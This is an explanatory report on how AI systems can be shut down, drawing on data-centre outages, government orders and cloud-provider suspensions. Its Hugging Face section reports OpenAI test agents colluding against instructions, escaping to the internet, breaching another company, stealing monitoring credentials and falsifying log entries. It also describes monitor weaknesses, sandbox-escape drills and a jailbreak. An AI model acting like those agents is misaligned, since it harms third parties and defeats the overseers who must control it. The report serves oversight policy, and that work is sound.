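Copies like those that kept Naver and Careem running would also keep an AI service running. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, from the financial technology publisher A-Team Insight, makes this argument about banks and trading firms. They need systems that move automatically to another region when one fails, so an AI application built this way may only slow down when a government closes one data centre. The closure could also interrupt settlement or trading systems unrelated to the AI.

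Some organisations practise for the loss of a data centre. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which operates South Korea's nuclear plants, cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to test its standby site. An AI company that ran such drills would be well prepared if an official cut its power without warning.

A power cut at one site therefore does the most harm to services that have no working copy elsewhere. If an AI service has such a copy and a hospital's systems in the same building don't, the cut mainly hurts the hospital. Governments can pay for copies of the services they most need to protect. South Korea's plan, for instance, puts the system that manages donated organs, tissue and blood in its highest class. These copies would make a shutdown less harmful to bystanders but no more effective against the AI. Setting them up will take time, since the committee's proposed timetable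 for the whole public sector runs to 2030.

Developers may not be able to protect a very large AI service this well. AI capacity costs $50 billion or more per gigawatt, mostly because of the chips, according to the Journal's report. Few companies would therefore keep a large spare site idle. If a developer lost a main site, users would probably have a slower or rationed service until it found more chips.

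### Keeping AI chips apart

Operators could also protect bystanders by putting AI chips in their own rooms or buildings, so that they can cut off the chips and leave everything else running. A-Team Insight similarly argues that operators should be able to isolate an individual high-risk program without disabling unrelated services. Physical separation is cruder, but it would still work when nobody knows which server the program is on.

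Somebody would have to decide which chips count as AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that US export controls already make this distinction. It proposes that governments centralise and track AI chips, which would also help with a shutdown. It also proposes separating chips by network. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to join a large training run. The slow connection would presumably also delay anyone copying a model's weights out.

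The power controls are fairly ordinary equipment. After the Pangyo fire, the South Korean government asked the building's operator for a way to cut power to one area at a time without anyone entering it. Daejeon shows that such controls alone aren't enough to shut down one room and keep the others running. The burning room lost its power hours before the rest of the building, but the other rooms then had to shut down because their cooling no longer worked properly. An AI room would need its own cooling, or at least cooling that could fail without affecting other rooms.

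There seems to be no published estimate of what all this would cost. It might be fairly cheap in a new building, because a 10 MW room of AI chips already represents about $500 million of equipment and infrastructure, at $50 billion per gigawatt, and needs heavy electrical and cooling equipment whether or not that equipment is separate. The cloud provider would also lose some freedom to place AI servers next to the customers' other machines.

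Separating equipment is harder in a building that is already running than in a new one. The Daejeon fire started while workers were doing this, moving batteries away from servers. The contract was worth 3.04 billion won, and the damage was about 115 times that. Better contractors would have lowered the risk, but an operator with hundreds of customers might reasonably prefer to wait and separate the equipment in its next building.

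Even complete separation would protect only neighbours who don't use the AI chips. A hospital that kept its records in the next room would keep access to them, but its doctors would lose any dictation service that ran on a model in the AI room. The separation rule would also have to cover small customers, such as the firm in Colgan and colleagues' colocation scenario. If that firm's machines stood among everyone else's, the operator would again have to find the right ones or cut off the neighbours too.

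## A developer stopping its own agents: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone's help, because it had launched them itself, as part of a test, on computers it controlled. It did not have to deal with backup generators or other companies' machines in the same building. Even so, more than eight days passed between the first breach and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents. OpenAI took another ten days to find and shut down the last known version in the model family mainly responsible.

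The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, against OpenAI's intentions, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards in place. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and they expect it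 made errors they did not catch.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack, according to its technical report, published on 26 August. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised communication channel and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

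On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software service, and it failed. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were on the internet again.

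The responders had fixed the flaw they knew about. But the leaders did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered, although the internal team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack, but what they saw either did not reach the right people or did not seem serious enough to justify a lasting stop. A failure to notice therefore only partly explains why OpenAI was slow. The test itself probably contributed. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so responders may have found signs of an attack less alarming there than elsewhere.

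### How the attack on Hugging Face ended

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to get the agents locked out of a customer's system they had taken over. The response came about two days after the first breach. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend cover had been weaker.

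Many of the agents had already stopped by then. METR found that a large share of them ended at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, and that all eleven agents it had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR thinks an external process probably killed them but does not know what it was, and OpenAI's list of key events does not mention it. The remaining agents continued the attack and copied Hugging Face's private source code at about 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours later. Removing many of the agents in a group, even the ones directing the others, may therefore weaken an attack without stopping it.

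Hugging Face could lock the agents out but could not switch them off, because it did not control the models. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks instead. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had informed law enforcement but still did not know which model was responsible. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Published weights make a model harder to shut down, but they also meant that no outside company could cut off Hugging Face's access to the model during its response.

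OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### From the alert to the last copy

OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity by internal accounts at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of a research computing cluster. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, so the agents had at least some of the means to turn OpenAI's monitoring against it, a danger that Colgan and colleagues warn of.

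| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | The first active ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and outbound network access from the research systems where agents ran their code | Less than 36 hours |
| 23 July | All known work using the research model's family (OpenAI also locked down the weights) | About 4 days |
| 25 July | Training and use of the research model and models derived from it | About 6 days |
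| 29 July | One more saved version from the same family, which had seen little use | About 10 days |

Once OpenAI was investigating its own agents, it took only about a day to identify who had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and it had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

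Switching off the agents was easy in that OpenAI had the authority and access to do it. It was able to block the test causing the trouble within a day and a half. Making sure nothing else was running took much longer. In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and the next day it shut down another saved version from the same family. The South Korean government had similar trouble counting its systems after the Daejeon fire. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt all tests of a given kind, or all tests using a given kind of agent, across the company.

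The agents were also easier to stop because they were trying to get a better score on a test, not to keep themselves running. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automated grader. Agents with the same access that were trying to avoid a shutdown could have used the six days after 13 July to prepare for one. If they had also been running on machines OpenAI didn't control, the company might not have been able to stop them.

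### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI made pausing the default response to a serious alert without waiting for a law such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

The procedure starts with automated monitors, which check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working it writes out before and between actions, for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm then begins. If both steps took the full time, the agents could keep running for about an hour after detection, compared with the five and a half hours that passed on 19 July between the alert and the first stops.

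OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to the alert, a step towards the fully automatic shutdown it wants for severe cases. It now requires the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For its more capable Astra models, it requires the monitoring for all tool use.

According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. A pause within an hour of that page would presumably have prevented the attack. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents were very open in their chains of thought. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised or outside their task, and then carried on. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the monitoring would naturally do well on it. The claim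 also leaves out how many false alarms the monitors raise. If there are many, staff may get used to dismissing them, or OpenAI may find the pauses too expensive.

Responders would also have had to react differently to an earlier alarm than they did on 27 June, when they found the source of a genuine alert and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they should pause the run in such a case if OpenAI counts the alert as severe enough. In August, OpenAI was still working out which kinds of behaviour would qualify.

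The monitors are also only as reliable as the records they read. METR found small falsified entries, apparently tests of a technique, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both may be right if the monitors use different records from the ones METR received. More worryingly, the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

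### OpenAI's training pauses

The incident also led OpenAI to stop work that had not caused the breach. Over the summer it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen security and moved staff to safety work. On 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant.

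In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training and internal use of those models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

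The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, after a wider review of past activity, has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Hugging Face seems to have been by far the most serious case, but judging by the number, OpenAI had missed a good deal before July.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can halt its most important training, at least for a week or two, when its own systems alarm it. They are weaker evidence that others could rely on such a halt, because OpenAI decided what to stop, which repairs were sufficient and when to start again. Training resumed on 1 October and OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so outsiders counting on the pause may have been wrong for three weeks.

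The pauses are also little evidence of whether a developer would withdraw a product. The September pause covered training and internal use, so OpenAI's customers apparently kept their access and the company kept its revenue. Delaying a future model is costly, but switching off one already in paid use would lose money immediately and disrupt every business that had built on it.

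## A government order to cut access: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, only after the US government threatened it with criminal and civil penalties. Both were versions of a single model, released three days earlier, and customers were already paying to use them. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

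### Nine hours on a Friday

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

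Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic didn't comply. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

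Lutnick had told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that he had not ordered a general shutdown. His letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Officials had asked Anthropic at 1 pm to suspend both models for everyone.

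### Two accounts of the danger

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to either fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". Sacks said the restriction should end once Anthropic had fixed the problem. But an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which Anthropic could not achieve alone.

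Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. The company later reported that every other model in its own tests could reproduce the most serious result, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

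S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. The public evidence favours Anthropic's description of this particular jailbreak. But Fable 5 may still have been unsafe to leave running, because Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

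### Export law applied to a remote service

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had already used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. The procedure is very fast because BIS does not have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, and Kessler said it does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence usually requires.

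Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither had been the basis for a worldwide ban covering every foreigner.

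The weakest point is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might answer. The rules count "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But under the rules, giving someone a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. By analogy,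 access to a model shouldn't count as release just because someone could use it to copy the model's abilities.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The order's doubtful legal basis did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before objecting. A developer that went to court before complying might gain some time, but would risk prosecution if it left the model on.

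### What stopped and what kept running

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the rest on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

| | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 for customers | Off worldwide | Off worldwide | On worldwide, first through Anthropic's own services |
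| Mythos 5 for partner organisations | Off | Allowed for approved organisations | On for a set of US organisations; Anthropic still discussing others with the government |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred from both models | Allowed to use Mythos 5 only | Allowed to use both |
| Anthropic's US staff | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Other Claude models | On | On | On |

For four days, then, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more.

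The order did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or switch off any machines. The company must have kept the weights, since Fable 5 returned within a day of the controls ending. The other Claude models stayed available, so the data centres still had models to run.

Internal use probably continued too. Citizens and permanent residents on Anthropic's staff could still lawfully run both models. During those weeks the company compared Fable 5 with other models and trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The company and the researchers could hardly have done all this without running the model.

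So the order cut off the public but probably did not stop the model from running. That was enough to address the government's concern, which was people misusing the model. Such an order would do much less about a loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later were running in the company's internal test, and a ban on access by foreigners would have left them running as long as the staff in charge were American.

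### Why Anthropic could comply within hours

Lutnick had to write only to Anthropic, which controlled the service that nearly everyone used to reach the models. Some customers reached them through cloud providers instead. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke both models for all users of its Bedrock service, and that sessions in progress failed with errors. AWS therefore had to co-operate too, but a single request from Anthropic seems to have been enough. Anthropic reopened its own services on 1 July, before access returned on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, where it promised to restore the models as quickly as it could.

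If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have had very little effect. The export rules might not even have applied, since they generally exempt software that is already widely available.

Anthropic was also willing to obey a formal order. It held out against hours of requests and a 90-minute deadline, but complied with the order in under five hours, while telling its customers that the order was wrong. The company was valued at more than $900 billion and had just filed confidentially to go public, so it had strong reasons not to defy the Commerce Department. Someone running a stolen copy abroad would not have those reasons, and the department could do little to punish them.

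The timing also helped, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Few businesses could have come to depend on it, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be a much harder decision for the company and the government.

### Customers abroad

Foreign customers lost access without warning and had no say in getting it back. Their contracts gave them little protection, because Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in a Mondaq article on the British position, let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the model in a British data centre would not have helped either, because the supplier can shut the service down remotely.

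Companies also had to find out where they were using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might send requests to Fable 5 without an employee choosing that model. It warned that a company could breach the controls if a foreign employee used such a tool.

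Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the institutions shut out, as the blogger thezvi notes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so an order meant to make the model safer excluded some of the people best placed to check it.

Many Europeans already worried that relying on American technology gives the US government an off switch for their economies. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the case when it announced it was replacing the US data firm Palantir with a domestic supplier. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain is handing foreign powers "an effective kill switch" over its critical infrastructure and defence. ITPro also cites a survey by the privacy company Proton in which 74% of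 respondents said they worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton both sell alternatives to American products, so they benefit from this worry.

The argument is still sound, at least for the newest models. The United States cut off its closest allies along with its rivals in one evening, over a dispute with a domestic company. The damage was modest because the older Claude models stayed available, but they came from the same supplier under the same government, and another letter could have cut them off too.

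Boost's remedy, buying from British suppliers, works only if the model is also outside American control. A British cloud company that resells access to Claude would have lost Fable 5 like everyone else. A country could get real independence by running a model with published weights on its own machines, but the models available in that form may be weaker than the best American ones. A country that builds its own models may also gain the power to cut off other countries' access. Britain's export control laws could cover AI, according to Mondaq, and members of its Parliament have proposed adding a domestic shutdown power.

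### Is the power limited to dangerous models?

The administration has answered such fears by saying that it means to use this power on very few models. An official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos, and that only models at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Events fit this description in some respects, since Lutnick named two versions of one model and lifted the controls within three weeks.

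A limit set by the best model of June 2026 will soon cover most of the frontier, because other developers' new models will pass it. There were signs of this before the order ended. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

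The limit is also not written into law. Mayer Brown warns that if remote access to a model is an export, the same reasoning could apply to many other cloud products. When Lutnick lifted part of the order, he reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not bring new models to the government voluntarily.

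An unwritten limit depends on trust in the officials applying it, and Anthropic had reason to doubt them. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal basis for the June order plausible but argues that Congress should set standards and a process for any such power. Days before the letter, Amodei had himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism.

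The reply is therefore fair in saying that the government cut off few models, but it overlooks the number of people affected. Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody accused more than a handful of them of wrongdoing, and Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them.

If developers verified their users' nationality in advance, the next order could cut off foreigners and spare American customers. Such an order would do the United States much less harm. That would remove one of the government's main reasons to hesitate, so Washington might use it more readily.

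## Cloud providers cutting off customers: Parler, Nayara Energy and Unit 8200

The US government cut off access to Fable 5 by writing to the developer. If a developer refused to act, officials could turn to the cloud provider whose machines it rents. There is no well-known case of a provider cutting off a frontier developer, but Amazon has cut off the social network Parler, and Microsoft has cut off the oil refiner Nayara Energy and the military intelligence unit Unit 8200. Amazon announced its decision three days after the event that prompted it, while Microsoft took seven weeks to act against Unit 8200.

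### Parler, January 2021

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. It claimed 15 million accounts and ran on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS says it had complained for weeks about posts encouraging violence. On 6 January 2021 rioters stormed the US Capitol. On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 pm the next day, and the site went offline overnight, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

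Parler sued on the morning of 11 January. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct any breach, and that AWS had first told it of a breach only hours before the cut. Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS end the contract "immediately upon notice" if the customer was in breach. Parler did not deny being in breach, and admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On 21 January she declined to order AWS to restore the service, but she did not dismiss the underlying claims (PBS, *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says*, 2021). By then Parler had only a bare-bones web page, which relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, *Parler loses early legal battle*, 2021). It reopened with a smaller hosting company in mid-February, about five weeks after the cut.

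So a provider using its standard terms can cut off a customer first and argue about it afterwards. It may also be in a stronger legal position than a government. Parler made no free-speech claim because the First Amendment restrains only governments, but a customer cut off on a government's orders might well make one.

### Nayara Energy, July 2025

Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025. Microsoft then suspended its email, Teams accounts and other services, apparently without warning. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

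Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for urgent relief, and on 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft. Microsoft restored the services at 10 am on 30 July, before the hearing. Rediff (2025) dates the suspension to 28 July as well, which would mean the outage lasted two days. But that would have left Nayara very little time to prepare a lawsuit, so the outage may have begun earlier.

The judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to act, as Thyagarajan explains in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Nayara nevertheless said that the court had disposed of the case in its favour. The lawsuit probably helped get Nayara's services restored, but Microsoft was also in talks with European officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

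AWS had relied on a breach of contract that Parler did not deny. Microsoft was applying European sanctions to a customer in India, and Nayara argued that the suspension had no basis in Indian law or in the contract. A provider that cut off an AI company abroad because of an American order could face the same argument in a local court.

The refinery did cut its output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts, both effects of the sanctions.

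### Unit 8200, September 2025

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use, but Microsoft (2025) had announced in May that a review had found no evidence of a breach. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says that the review missed this use partly because the employees who knew most about it were the least forthcoming with the reviewers.

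Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled certain Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, after finding evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report. The cut was much narrower than Parler's, since the ministry kept its other Microsoft services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry also got a chance to show that its use had been within the rules.

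By then the unit seems to have moved most of what it needed. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished Guardian report, says the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to put them on AWS. Even if the transfer took two weeks, it moved the equivalent of a trillion-parameter model's weights every two and a half minutes on average.

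The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* reported that, according to Israeli military officials, the unit had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes a court filing that casts some doubt on this. In the filing, a representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, says the authorities have been unable to reach the original recordings of one suspect's calls since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the storage. If this single report is right, the block has kept a determined government out for over a year, but only from files that nobody had copied elsewhere.

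Unit 8200 does not seem to have needed to go to court. By May 2026 some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*.

### What a provider can do and what it can see

A cloud provider can suspend an account, revoke its credentials, stop the rented machines and lock the storage. Suspending the account may keep the customer out of the controls while the rented machines continue to run. Stopping the machines halts the model, and locking the storage prevents anyone from restarting it or copying it out. The provider would need to do both in every region to keep the model off its cloud, and then refuse to rent the customer new machines under another name.

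A cloud provider cutting off an advanced AI would also have to act before announcing anything. AWS gave Parler more than a day to prepare, which was reasonable for a social network, but a day is plenty of time to copy a model's weights. AWS's terms would have allowed a much shorter warning.

Deciding when to act is harder because the provider sees little of what its customers do. Because it bills them, it knows who pays and how many machines and how much storage they use. Microsoft never opened the customer's files during the Unit 8200 review. Its investigators worked from financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages, and found, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

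That limit was a promise, which a provider could presumably break in an emergency. Encryption is a firmer limit if only the customer holds the keys. Microsoft also says it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds.

A provider could probably recognise a large training run from its billing records, because thousands of chips would be running together for weeks. It could not tell from those records whether a finished model was answering customers' questions or hacking hospitals. Modal, for instance, heard from Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had taken over a customer's system.

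### Why providers hesitate over large customers

Parler had accepted AWS's standard contract and had little bargaining power. A large customer can negotiate a contract that removes the provider's right to suspend it. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports that, according to leaked documents, Israel's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon forbids them to restrict Israel's use of their services as Microsoft did, even if their own policies change. If the documents are accurate, the provider to which Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings had given up much of its power to cut Israel off. The terms that frontier AI developers have negotiated with cloud providers are mostly confidential.

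The money involved is also much larger. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose revenue and damage its investment. Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic. Amazon told officials about the jailbreak in Fable 5 but kept the model on its cloud until Anthropic asked Amazon to remove it.

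Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them, especially foreign ones. Banks and hospitals might likewise stop relying on cloud providers if one suddenly cut off an AI developer.

A provider's staff may also shield an important customer. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office left in 2026 after an investigation into whether local managers had been open about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft put its French office in charge in the meantime.

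Even so, Microsoft acted against a government customer and lost business to its competitors. It acted after a newspaper investigation, employee protests and investor pressure. A provider whose customer was running a dangerous AI system might have no leaked documents to prompt it, and would need to decide within hours.

### Developers with several suppliers

A provider's power over a frontier developer depends on how much of the developer's computing it hosts. For years OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, which had the first right to supply any new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025. A week later OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with AWS. It had also signed large contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

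Anthropic has called Amazon its main provider for training. In the autumn of 2025 it also announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and put $50 billion into its own data centres in Texas and New York. Most of these agreements run for several years, so Anthropic probably still uses the same sources of computing at the end of 2026, though their shares will have changed. Google trains mainly in its own data centres, so an official who wanted a cloud provider to stop Google's models would have to ask Google itself. Meta also trains mainly in its own data centres, and xAI built Colossus for itself.

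If a developer divides its computing equally among four suppliers and one cuts it off, the developer keeps 75% of its capacity and can ration the service or move users to smaller models. The model keeps running, and the supplier loses its quarter of the developer's business, probably to the other three, so it has little reason to go first. Suppliers have more power over training, because a single large run needs its chips close together. If the run is in one supplier's building, that supplier can stop it alone, at least until the developer finds enough chips elsewhere.

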